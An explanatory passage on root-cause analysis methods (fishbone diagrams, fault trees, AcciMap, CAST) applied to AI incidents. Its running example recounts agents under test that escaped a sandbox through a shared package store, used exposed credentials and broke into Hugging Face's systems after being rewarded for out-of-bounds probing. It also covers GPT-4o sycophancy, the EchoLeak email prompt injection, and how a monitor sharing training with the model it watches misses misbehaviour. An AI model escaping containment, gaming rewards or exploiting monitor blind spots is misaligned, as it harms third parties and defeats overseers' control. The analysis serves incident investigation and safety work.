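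Card also disputes that the last link is the best place to intervene. He expects a bar-code reader that forces nurses to identify the patient to prevent more errors than a better printer, even though the reader acts close to the harm. Similarly, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tried a production harness and system prompt that, in preliminary experiments, could cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. These measures don't require any change to training, but they protect only the places where OpenAI applies them.

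Card's verdict is too harsh for small problems. He lists the English National Health Service among the bodies that promoted five whys, but by 2022 NHS England and NHS Improvement were recommending it only for "a very superficial review of a simple problem" and advising against it as a key technique for incidents in complex systems. The same limit seems right for AI. Two or three whys should be enough for an ordinary fault, such as the request limit that kept a customer-service agent from looking up orders.

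### Branches, evidence and asking how

One reply to Card is to let the chain branch. The investigator writes down every answer that the evidence supports and asks why about each. NHS England and NHS Improvement suggest first drawing a fishbone diagram to find other possible reasons, then using five whys to explore them. Branching would put both Hugging Face chains in one analysis, so the investigator wouldn't have to choose between the package store and the training runs. Card answers that even two chains would cover only two of his 30 pathways, but a patient team could draw more.

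Branches help much less when the cause is diffuse. An investigator could draw a branch for each change that OpenAI named in the GPT-4o update, but not for every thumbs-up from a user. Each branch would also end at a change that had looked beneficial, and the suspected problem was the combination of changes.

Another reply is to demand evidence at each step, which is closer to what Toyota intended. This would have removed the pigeons from the monument story. Evidence is harder to get for a model, because an investigator can't inspect a disposition directly as she can a worn rail. She can read transcripts, check which behaviour earned reward, and run the model again. For a diffuse cause, she needs evidence about rates over many runs, since one rewarded shortcut proves very little. Demanding evidence doesn't find such a cause, but it shows where the chain becomes a hypothesis. In the GPT-4o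 chain this happens at the second step, where OpenAI writes "may have" and "likely".

Some investigators prefer to ask "How did the model become sycophantic?" instead of "Why?", because asking why encourages people to look for a culprit. An answer to "how" is a description, which can include many small influences and the order in which they acted. Of the three replies, this one suits a diffuse cause best, provided that the investigator also demands evidence for the description. However, a description can go on indefinitely and may not identify anything to change.

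For GPT-4o, a good question would be how each reward signal OpenAI added changed the score of a flattering answer. OpenAI could begin to answer it without retraining by scoring pairs of frank and flattering answers under the old and new rewards. This would show whether the gap between their scores had changed and how much the user ratings contributed. It would not show the effects of fresher data or memory, unless those had also changed the rewards.

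## Sorting and combining causes with fishbone diagrams and fault trees

A team uses a fishbone diagram to collect possible causes of an accident before deciding which to investigate. The Japanese quality-control expert Kaoru Ishikawa popularised it in the 1960s, and engineers often call it an Ishikawa diagram. A fault tree, which American missile engineers developed at about the same time, shows how causes combine. A team can use a fishbone diagram to think of causes and then a fault tree to work out which of them had to occur together.

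### How a fishbone diagram works

To draw a fishbone diagram, people who know different parts of the system agree on a short description of the accident and write it at the right-hand end of a horizontal line. The description is the fish's head and the line is its spine. The group then draws a slanting bone for each category of cause. Factories commonly use people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. Everyone proposes possible causes, and the group writes each one on the bone for its category. If they ask why a possible cause arose, they add the answers as smaller bones branching off it. For the worker who slipped on compressor oil, the cracked seal would go under materials, the missing inspections under methods and the poor lighting under environment.

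For the July 2026 intrusion, the head might read "Agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems". The table below lists the diagram's six bones and adds a column for evidence, which an ordinary fishbone lacks.

| Bone | Candidate causes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards for out-of-bounds probing; training in persistence and collaboration | OpenAI found rewarded examples and rising trends, but has reported no ablation. |
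| Tasks | Problems that probably had no honest solution; a warning that unintended approaches would fail | Agents mostly discussed unsolved tasks. Nobody has reported a run without them. |
| Harness and safeguards | No production system prompt, classifiers or automatic review | In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the production set-up greatly reduced the behaviour. |
| Infrastructure | A package store that agents shared and could use to reach the internet | Engineers can check the flaw on a copy of the old version. |
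| Monitoring and response | Warnings in May and June that did not stop the runs | The dates are on record. The effect of an earlier stop is a guess. |
| Hugging Face | Exposed login credentials and software weaknesses | Agents used both. |

A fishbone diagram has room for both the package store and the rewards, unlike a single chain of whys, and it gives training its own bone. An outside investigator without access to the training records can mark that bone "unknown", so her readers can at least see where the analysis is incomplete.

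Without the added column, however, the diagram doesn't distinguish tested causes from merely suggested ones. It also doesn't show how much each cause mattered, so a missing system prompt and an unanswered alert get bones of the same size even if one mattered ten times as much. It leaves out interactions too. A task with no honest solution may do little harm unless the agent working on it is persistent, and the same persistence may do little harm on a solvable task, but the fishbone puts the two causes on separate bones with nothing to connect them.

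The labels on the bones can also mislead. "Training data" names a place to look for a cause, not the cause itself. Nearly everything a language model does depends on its training data, so no evidence could show that the label was wrong. An experiment could disprove a causal claim such as "Training tasks rewarded agents for getting round missing tools, and this made them more likely to probe infrastructure." A team should replace the labels with claims like this before voting on which bones matter most.

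### How the categories steer the search

People tend to find causes for whichever categories they have drawn on a fishbone diagram. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel named this problem in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), a study of eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The causes that investigators found reflected those assumptions, and then became the list of things to fix.

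If a company's incident form offered only software, network and human error as categories, staff investigating the Hugging Face intrusion could enter the package store, the shared login and the decision to let the run continue. The form would look thorough even though nobody had asked what the agents had learned to do for reward. Adding a training category would fix this omission, but investigators may still find only the causes they look for. A team of training researchers, for example, may trace every failure to the rewards and overlook an expired password.

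*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents categories designed for people who have little information beyond press reports. The categories cover a system's goal, the methods its developers used to build it and the technical problem that made it fail. Outsiders nearly always know the goal, can often find out the methods and seldom learn the technical cause, so annotators work in that order and use each answer to narrow the options for the next.

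In their 2023 version, Pittaras and McGregor work through a case in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. An annotator labels the system's goal as translation, then looks up earlier translation incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Those incidents and expert advice suggest how such systems usually work and fail. The annotator ends with two probable causes, "limited training data" and "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the examples the system learned from. Both are plausible because Arabic has many dialects, but nobody in this process has examined Facebook's data.

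In the taxonomy, annotators mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are only fairly confident, and they attach the passage and reasoning behind it. Among the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were potential. The share must be higher for technical causes alone if, as Pittaras and McGregor say, the goals are nearly always known. They also gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes, which is a good argument against methods that identify only one.

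Old labels can influence new ones in this procedure. If annotators blamed the first few translation failures on distributional bias, the next annotator will see that label when she looks up similar cases and is more likely to choose it. Distributional bias might then appear to be the most common cause of translation failures in a later count only because annotators repeated earlier labels. Checking for this requires going back to the individual cases and reading the passages and comments attached to each label.

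Even a correct label may be too broad to act on. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The database attributes the incident to "distributional bias", but with more information, an investigator might learn whether the instructions to human raters had led to biased feedback. If so, a developer could rewrite the instructions.

Categories also go out of date. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that a taxonomy of methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories fixes this but makes old and new records harder to compare. Comparability hardly matters on a fishbone diagram for a single accident, so investigators have little reason to keep categories that no longer fit.

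### Matching categories to evidence

Ezell and colleagues built their framework for AI agents and identified the evidence an investigator needs for each part of it. The framework covers system factors, such as training and the harness; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, such as failing to notice information, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad course of action, or carrying out a sensible plan badly. The term "cognitive errors" refers to visible flaws in the agent's behavior and does not imply that it has a human-like mind.

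In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents often wrote that breaking into the company was outside their task, so most of them had apparently not misunderstood their limits. In the framework's terms, the error was in their decisions. This only partly explains the intrusion, because Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the causes closest to an incident and hold that these errors arise from system and contextual factors.

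Each category of cause requires different evidence. User prompts, web pages the agent read and details of its tools can reveal contextual factors. To find cognitive errors, an investigator mainly needs the agent's reasoning and its record of responses and actions. These also give clues to system factors, but to examine the role of training she needs the developer's documentation, including a log of the data, feedback and learning methods used for each new version. An outsider who has only a transcript can therefore often say what the agent got wrong, and sometimes what in its surroundings prompted the mistake, but can rarely say how training contributed.

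Researchers found that a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, called EchoLeak, let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter it as a system factor. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's requests or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, because public advisories left out the records that would have shown this. Training the model to separate commands from ordinary text might fix the first fault but would do little for the second.

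Some of this evidence disappears quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. The agents left their first notes in OpenAI's package store in May, about two months before the intrusion. An investigator of a similar incident among customers might find the early records already deleted unless somebody had extended the retention period in time.

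### How a fault tree combines causes

A fault tree begins with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down to basic events that the analyst does not break down further. The levels are connected by gates. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen to produce the one above, while an OR gate means that any of them is enough. A fishbone diagram has no gates, so two investigators can agree on every cause in it and still disagree about how those causes combined to produce the accident, a disagreement that a fault tree would show.

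A simple tree for the intrusion has an AND gate beneath the top event, "agents get into Hugging Face's systems". Three things had to be true:

- The agents could reach the internet.
- They were willing to leave the bounds of their task in order to pass.
- Hugging Face had openings they could use.

Internet access has an OR gate below it, whose inputs are the flaw in the package store and any other route. OpenAI's experience in July supports using an OR gate here, since engineers closed the routes they knew about and agents were back online within days.

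Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, which are groups of basic events that together guarantee the top event but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. This tree has two. The first consists of the store flaw, the agents' willingness and the openings at Hugging Face, and the second replaces the store flaw with another route. Patching the store would break only the first set. Removing the agents' willingness would break both, and so would closing the openings at Hugging Face, although agents could then look for openings at another company.

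An event in every minimal cut set passes the but-for test, because the top event cannot happen without it. Neither of the two leaking compressors passes the test, but the tree still shows that both need repairing, because an OR gate joins the leaks and each leak is a minimal cut set by itself.

Engineers mostly use fault trees to work out what could go wrong. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), for instance, review them among the classical techniques that could help to model the risks of advanced AI. To work out what did go wrong, an investigator can use the formal theory of "actual causality" developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which applies the but-for test while holding selected parts of the situation fixed. Under their 2005 definition, the investigator may imagine that the second compressor was dry and ask whether the first leak would then have made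 a difference. It would, so each leak counts as a cause. Under a stricter definition from 2015, she may hold facts fixed only as they actually were, so the two leaks together are the cause and each leak is a part of it. Mathematical work in 2026 applied the different definitions to fault trees and showed how minimal cut sets give rise to actual causes, so a tree drawn to predict failures can also help to explain one.

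Fault trees are useful for analyzing training, where several changes may each fail the but-for test. In the invented GPT-4o example, three changes each took 2 points off a frank answer's 3-point lead, so any two are enough to put flattery ahead. A fault tree can represent this with a voting gate that requires two of its three inputs. The minimal cut sets are the three possible pairs. OpenAI would have to remove two of the changes, because removing only one leaves a pair that is still enough to put flattery ahead.

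The approach fails when a cause is diffuse. Suppose that 100 equal training influences push a model towards flattery and any 50 are enough to produce it. The tree then has about 10²⁹ minimal cut sets, far too many to list. The analyst can merge all 100 influences into one event, such as "user ratings favoured flattery", but the tree then doesn't show how they combined. Fault trees also treat an event as something that happens or doesn't, while a training influence usually makes a behaviour more or less likely. Analysts can handle this by assigning probabilities to the events, as long as they consider whether the events are independent.

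### When a model and its monitor share a cause

Many developers use one AI model to monitor another. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases and its monitor has a blind spot covering 10% of cases. Misbehaviour escapes notice only if both happen in the same case, so they belong under an AND gate. If they are independent, both happen in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases.

Now suppose that the two models have some training in common, and that this shared influence makes both failures happen together in 5% of cases. The separate rates are still 10%, so tests of either model alone would give the same results as before. Each failure already occurs in the 5% of cases that the shared influence affects. To reach 10% overall, it must also occur in about one in 19 of the remaining cases (0.05 ÷ 0.95). If the remaining failures are independent, the joint rate is:

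0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

Misbehaviour therefore goes unnoticed in about 5.3% of cases, more than five times the first estimate of 1%. The monitor misses about 53% of the model's misbehaviour, although its blind spot covers only 10% of cases overall.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. A standard example is a flood that disables a pump and its backup at once. The analyst adds the shared cause to the tree as a basic event that feeds both branches. That event then forms a minimal cut set by itself, so a single cause can defeat both apparent layers of protection.

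The calculation also suggests that a developer should test a monitor on misbehaviour by the model it watches, since that is where a shared blind spot would show. A monitor that catches 90% of the examples engineers wrote themselves may still miss much of what the model does. But a high miss rate on the model's misbehaviour would not prove that training was responsible, because some misbehaviour is hard for any monitor to spot. Separating these explanations would take an experiment, such as comparing the monitor with one from a different developer or retraining it without the suspected influence.

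The same concern applies to investigators who use AI. For example, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of agents in an attack that the model had taken part in. An agent and a judge with the same training could in principle both tend to excuse certain behaviour.

### Language models that infer causes

Drawing a fault tree takes time and expert knowledge, and the number of AI incidents is growing. In a four-week course project, *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) therefore tried using language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe the project as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis. Mylius hoped the approach could gather causes from many past incidents, and perhaps from imagined future ones, to show which risks to address first. He recommended using it only with its shortcomings in mind.

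The most serious limit is the information missing from the reports. A language model can't recover a reward signal that no news article mentions, however many articles it reads. It can only suggest one from its general knowledge of how such systems fail. That suggestion is a reasonable candidate cause on a fishbone diagram, but it is risky as a basic event in a fault tree, where the gates can make a guess look like a deduction. Adding up inferred causes over many incidents doesn't solve this, since the totals may reflect the model's general knowledge rather than what happened.

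Mylius's later *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) gives some idea of how reliable such readings are, although it concerns classification rather than fault trees. It describes a tool that had processed every incident then in the AI Incident Database. Spot checks suggested that the tool's harm ratings might differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Commentary in the original reports had also led to misclassifications, so Mylius had the tool rate severity from a summary of the harms alone. He advised readers to treat any trends as illustrative.

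MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on this kind of work, using 10 incidents. On the "causal" categories, all eight agreed with the experts' joint verdict more often than the experts had at first agreed with each other. But those categories cover only whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A model could answer all three correctly for the flattering GPT-4o without identifying the role of user ratings.

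MIT also told the reviewers to use only the reports. This made the comparison fair, but it meant the pilot measured whether people and models read the same text in the same way. They could all agree on a cause that the developer's training records would rule out. Agreement among the eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

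Shentu (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, gives language models the more limited role of suggesting causes that the human analyst may have left out of the tree she drew. Shentu's test case was a car's lane-keeping system, but the approach would also suit AI incidents. For example, a model might suggest that the monitor and the agent learned from the same ratings. That suggestion is useful even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as somebody checks it before adding it to the tree.

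## Mapping causes across organisational levels with AcciMap

An AcciMap is a chart that arranges an accident's causes by level, from equipment up to government. It is meant to help answer questions such as who connected the agents' sandboxes to OpenAI's package store, what those people wanted to achieve, and which rules they worked under. An analyst can enter the flaw in the store in a fault tree without asking these questions.

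### Why organisations drift towards accidents

AcciMap grew out of a theory of accidents that Rasmussen presented in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He objected to the usual verdict of human error because written instructions never cover every circumstance, so even competent people depart from them. Civil servants can even cause disruption on purpose by following every rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, although people may have broken it for years without harm.

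Rasmussen pictured an organisation's work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push the work towards the limit of safe operation. This can happen without anyone choosing to be unsafe, because people vary how they work from day to day and keep whatever turns out to be cheaper or easier. Safety campaigns push the work back from that limit, but only while they are running.

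Backup safeguards can hide this drift. If a plant has three safeguards and one lapses, nothing visible happens, and staff may conclude that they can do without it. Whether they are right depends on the other two, which other departments may maintain. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and working patterns, all trying to keep costs down, and they could not easily see how these decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that if somebody prevents the final act that triggers an accident like this, something else will very likely trigger it later.

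He based this on court reports about Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and other disasters. Such reports can't show how many organisations under the same pressure stayed within the limit, so investigators should look for drift without assuming it occurred.

### How an analyst builds the map

Rasmussen demonstrated the chart on a truck that ran off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The analyst first names the critical event, here the loss of control over a dangerous cargo, and then sets out what physically happened. The truck was going too fast on a narrow road that another truck had blocked. It ended up in the ditch and its tank ruptured. These facts go in the bottom two levels, one for equipment and surroundings and the other for physical processes and people's actions. HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap* limits the surroundings to those that help make sense of the sequence of events.

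Next, the analyst lists everyone whose decisions shaped those facts, such as the people who planned the road, maintained it, scheduled the trip or designed the tank. Each contribution goes in a box at the contributor's level, which may be the company, local government, a regulator or national government. The analyst also asks what each person was trying to do, because Rasmussen thought accidents came from the side effects of decisions people made in their ordinary work. A scheduler facing stiff competition, for instance, might leave too little time for driving in snow.

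Finally, the analyst draws the arrows. An arrow from the maintenance budget to the state of the road means that the budget contributed to it, and an "and" sign marks where several conditions had to coincide. Engineers had drawn causal trees and event trees for decades, and Svedung and Rasmussen (2002), in *Graphic representation of accident scenarios*, credited these diagrams with giving teams an overview of complicated events and a way to communicate their assumptions. AcciMap's main addition is the levels, which make it obvious when the analyst has stopped at the driver, because the rows above are empty.

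### Eight methods on the Uber collision

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. Uber's engineers had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because it might brake for obstacles that weren't there.

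*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) analysed the collision with eight methods to help choose one for a possible national body that would investigate road collisions in Britain.

| Method | What the analyst draws | Main result for the Uber collision |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | A timeline with a row for each participant | The driver looked up about half a second before impact. |
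| Fault tree | Events joined by gates | The pedestrian crossed in an unsuitable place, the emergency brake was off, and the driver reacted too late. |
| Bow-tie | Threats on one side of a hazard, consequences on the other | None of the defences against six threats worked. |
| HFACS | A table of failures in four set categories | Uber overloaded the driver and failed to identify risky behaviour in its test programme. |
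| FRAM | A network of functions that can vary | Seven of 13 functions departed from safe operation. |
| EAST | Networks of tasks, information and participants | Nine of 16 tasks, eight of 26 items of information and five of 19 participants fell short. |
| CAST | A hierarchy of controls | Every level had flaws, mostly in control and fewer in feedback. |
| AcciMap | Causes arranged by level | 39 decisions, actions and events at eight levels led to the collision. |

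AcciMap and CAST were the only methods that covered every level from equipment to government. The AcciMap begins with the lack of international and national standards for testing self-driving cars. Below that, it shows that California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars in a permit dispute, the governor of Arizona encouraged the company to test there instead, and companies competed to release the first fully autonomous car. The fault tree shows that the brake was off and the driver distracted, but not why Uber was testing in Arizona.

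Stanton and colleagues judged AcciMap the best of the eight, but some of their criteria favoured it. They checked whether each method covered Rasmussen's levels and his seven principles about accidents, and they conceded that a method based on his work was bound to do well. Even so, AcciMap covered only six of the principles. It missed drift, because a static map can't show an organisation moving towards the limit. They suggested combining AcciMap with diagrams of feedback loops.

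The perception software, which identifies what the car's sensors detect, takes up little of the map. The RAC Foundation, which sponsored the study, published a version for policymakers. In it, one box reads "Vehicle classifies object at 3rd attempt" and another reads "Design of Uber vehicle automation system", but no box explains why the software had trouble. Ten of the 21 recommendations are for governments, regulators or standards bodies, and none is that Uber should find out why its software failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle.

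Stanton and colleagues had to rely on a preliminary report and news coverage. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, contrary to the impression that it succeeded on its third attempt. The NTSB also found that street lamps lit the road, whereas Stanton and colleagues had believed it was unlit and recommended improving the lighting.

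The NTSB identified causes at several of the higher levels without an AcciMap. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors, and named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An AcciMap does not rank causes this way, which keeps attention from settling on the driver but leaves the reader to work out which of the 39 boxes mattered most.

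### An AcciMap of the Hugging Face intrusion

For the July 2026 intrusion, the critical event is that agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems. The table lists the boxes at each level and the arrows leading from them. It leaves out training, which has no obvious row.

| Level | Boxes | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | European reporting rules might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. | Perhaps OpenAI's response to early warnings |
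| Company | OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities and left out production safeguards. It gave many sandboxes access to one package store. | The agents' freedom to act and to reach one another |
| Staff | A team saw the message board in May but did not trigger a wider response. On-call staff let a run continue in June. Evaluations resumed on July 7. | Further opportunities for the agents |
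| Agents' actions | Agents shared methods, reached the internet and looked for ways to satisfy a scorer. | The critical event |
| Equipment and surroundings | The store had flaws, many tasks probably had no honest solution, and Hugging Face credentials were public. | The agents' actions |

A fuller map would give Hugging Face its own boxes at the company and staff levels, since people there also made decisions about credentials and software.

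The top row is the weakest. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raised the possibility that Europe's rules don't cover the internal research model. But a duty to report could have prevented the intrusion only if OpenAI had recognised the events of May and June as worth reporting, and its leaders apparently didn't know that the message board existed. An analyst might include this box mainly to avoid leaving the row empty.

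The company row fits Rasmussen's model better. OpenAI says that its network controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time, and some tasks did need outside software. Agents had also overstepped before without obvious harm. On May 13, one used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, and on May 26, others used such credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 episode was connected to the intrusion. An investigator would expect to find episodes like these if safeguards were weakening unnoticed.

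They don't establish drift, however, because that would require evidence of pressure, and OpenAI's account doesn't say whether deadlines, costs or workload influenced the decision to keep the June run going. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's report for including essentially no reasoning from employees, which an AcciMap needs to explain staff decisions as well as date them. The outside investigation doesn't supply this evidence either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, after most of the decisions in the staff row.

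The map also separates groups that accounts of the incident often treat as one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is true of the company as a whole, but different people saw different signs. Separate boxes for the May team, the June responders and the July leaders direct attention to why the information didn't pass between them.

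### Where training belongs

Training is hard to place on an AcciMap because it is a company decision, an activity and a property of the equipment. OpenAI decided what to reward. The training runs took place in May and June, before the intrusion. By July, the model that the agents ran on had the resulting disposition.

The simplest choice is to put one box at the bottom of the map, such as "The model tended to probe its surroundings when stuck". An outsider can often support this claim with transcripts. But investigators then record the tendency without explaining it, like the snow on the road in Rasmussen's example.

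Moving the box up to the company level places it beside the people who can change the training, but it also suggests that they chose the result. For example, "OpenAI rewarded probing" sounds like a company policy. OpenAI says it did not intend to create the impossible task of May 8, during which an agent first tried to break out through the store. Its investigators found the rewarded cheating in the training records only afterwards.

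A third option is to split training into three boxes: OpenAI designs the tasks and rewards, agents earn reward for out-of-bounds behaviour, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. This is more accurate, and each box can have its own evidence. But the boxes end up far apart on a crowded map, where a reader may not see that they belong together.

The analyst could instead add a level for model development, between the staff and the agents' actions. It would include the data, rewards, faulty tasks and monitoring of training runs, and an investigator who left it empty would have to explain why. Rasmussen's levels can be changed, and Stanton and colleagues used eight, including two for national and international bodies that Stanton had helped to add in 2017. The objection is that the usual levels show who has authority over whom, while model development is an earlier period of work with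 its own managers and staff.

The order of events is also difficult to show on a single map. The research model was in training while the first message board was in use. If OpenAI is right that training reinforced unauthorised messaging, a weakness in the store helped shape the model, and agents running on that model later exploited the store again. Without a time axis, the arrows would run from the store to the model and back.

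A second map can separate the two periods. Its critical event would be the model acquiring a tendency to go out of bounds, and it would have its own company, staff and equipment levels. A developer with full training records should probably draw this second map, but an outsider would do better to use the extra level and a box marked "unknown".

Rasmussen's idea of drift fits the second map well. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, much as workers keep shortcuts that save effort. OpenAI's finding that probing became more frequent during one training run is consistent with this. The comparison doesn't fully extend to Rasmussen's preferred remedy, which was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible and give people practice in working near them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, some agents wrote that the attack might be outside their task and carried on, so seeing the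 boundary wasn't enough, and the rewards would also have to discourage crossing it.

### How far to trust the map

A useful method should be reliable, meaning that different analysts reach similar conclusions with it, and valid, meaning that those conclusions are right. Stanton and colleagues called these arguably the most important criteria for a method, but found little or no evidence about either for most of the eight methods. In the RAC Foundation's version, three experts rated the evidence for AcciMap as "medium" on both counts. They rated fault trees "high" and gave five methods no rating. These ratings are judgements about the evidence and don't measure how often analysts agree.

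There is reason to expect analysts to disagree, because AcciMap has no built-in list of causes and leaves them to decide whom to include. The 19 "actors" in the Uber analysis include the car, its driver, the bicycle, the road and a sign. Another team might have left some of these out or added the company's investors. According to the *RCIP Feasibility Study*, the RAC Foundation later set out to try AcciMap in real investigations. *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) provides a list of standard factors with definitions and examples. Such a list should make maps easier to compare, but two analysts may still choose the same wrong factor.

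The arrows are a particular problem because they all look equally certain. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the governor's decision to welcome Uber was "likely" based on expected economic growth, but the map shows that growth in a plain box like any other, without the "likely". Stanton and Salmon, in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, go further and describe the broader influences as "necessary for the collision to occur". That is a but-for claim, which drawing an arrow doesn't test. Without the governor's welcome, the car might not have been on that road, but Uber could have had a similar crash in another state. The missing international standard, had it existed, might still have allowed a lone test driver.

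Analysts could reduce this problem by using different lines for different kinds of evidence. In the Hugging Face map, a solid arrow could run from the missing production safeguards to the agents' actions, because OpenAI has at least preliminary experiments on that link. The arrow from rewards to the model's disposition would be dashed until someone ran an ablation, and the arrow from European reporting rules would be fainter still.

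If an AcciMap gives most of its space to regulators and managers, dashed lines won't correct the imbalance. An investigator can fill the upper rows from laws, press reports and company statements, while the model's disposition stays in one unexplained box because the evidence for it is private or doesn't yet exist. The recommendations then tend to address the levels with the most boxes, as they did in the Uber study.

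This is sometimes reasonable. The NTSB expected Uber's experimental software to have limitations, and argued that the danger depended on the safeguards around it. By that reasoning, a second test driver or a working emergency brake could have prevented the death whatever was wrong with the software. The same argument supports better sandboxes for research models. It is weaker when a developer reuses the model, or the training that shaped it, where the safeguards differ. Better incident reporting at OpenAI would not make such a model less likely to probe its surroundings.

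## Analysing failed controls with CAST

An AcciMap shows whose decisions contributed to an accident, but not what those people could find out about the process they were managing or how they could change it. Investigators examine both with CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which Leveson explained in a 2019 handbook. They look for failures of control, so the analysis naturally includes training, where developers try to control what a model learns, whereas an AcciMap has no natural place for it.

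### Safety as a control problem

CAST is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within limits, called constraints. A controller is whoever or whatever enforces a constraint, such as a manager, a company or a computer program. The controller acts on a process through control actions and receives information about its state through feedback. It also relies on a process model, which is a picture of the process that can be wrong or out of date.

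In the example of the compressor whose intact seal drips into a tray, suppose that a building manager is the controller and the cleaning contract is her control action. She believes that the tray takes two weeks to fill, but it takes one. Nobody tells her that it overflows, so she has no reason to correct her belief or change the contract. A CAST investigator would record the false belief and the missing feedback, and might recommend that the cleaners report a full tray.

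The oil on the floor is a hazard, which in STAMP means a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, an unfinished blog post summarising Leveson's handbook, gives the example of a corrupted backup, which does no harm until the main system fails. Nobody can control all outside conditions, so the aim is to keep the system out of the hazardous state.

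Leveson and John Thomas used the same model to develop STPA (System Theoretic Process Analysis), a method of looking for hazards before an accident. The analyst asks whether each control action could be unsafe if the controller omits it, performs it wrongly or at the wrong time, stops it too soon, or continues it too long. Emptying the tray every two weeks is unsafe because it comes too late. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes CAST as the "sister-process" for use after an incident. He notes that investigators have applied it to the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

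### The five steps

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Assemble the basic information: the loss, the hazard, the constraint that should have prevented it, and the events that led up to it.
2. Draw the control structure, with arrows for control actions and feedback.
3. Take each controller in turn and establish what it was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss, and why.
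4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
5. Draw up a programme of improvements.

Hindsight is especially likely to distort the third step. Entropic Thoughts treats phrases such as "the operator didn't" as a warning sign, because investigators have evidence that the operator lacked at the time. Investigators need to reconstruct what the operator could see, what she expected, and what else she had to deal with.

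The blog post also applies CAST to a software failure. In January 2023, a service stopped answering a customer's requests for almost two hours. Support staff traced the failure to two incompatible settings, blocked the combination and guaranteed that the problem would not recur. The blogger, who had worked on the system, re-examined the failure with CAST, which led him to ask why anyone had been able to turn on both settings, whether the engineers running the service and the developers who wrote it disagreed about the risk, and why one program waited for another without a time limit. Blocking the combination probably prevented the same fault, but without a time limit a different fault could still hang the service.

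Entropic Thoughts concludes that root-cause analysis is the wrong approach, because it means picking one convenient target from many causes. This is a fair criticism of the support staff's report. The criticism is weaker if root causes are defined as those whose removal would make a recurrence less likely, since an accident can have several. CAST can help investigators find more of them.

### A hundred incidents and one algorithm

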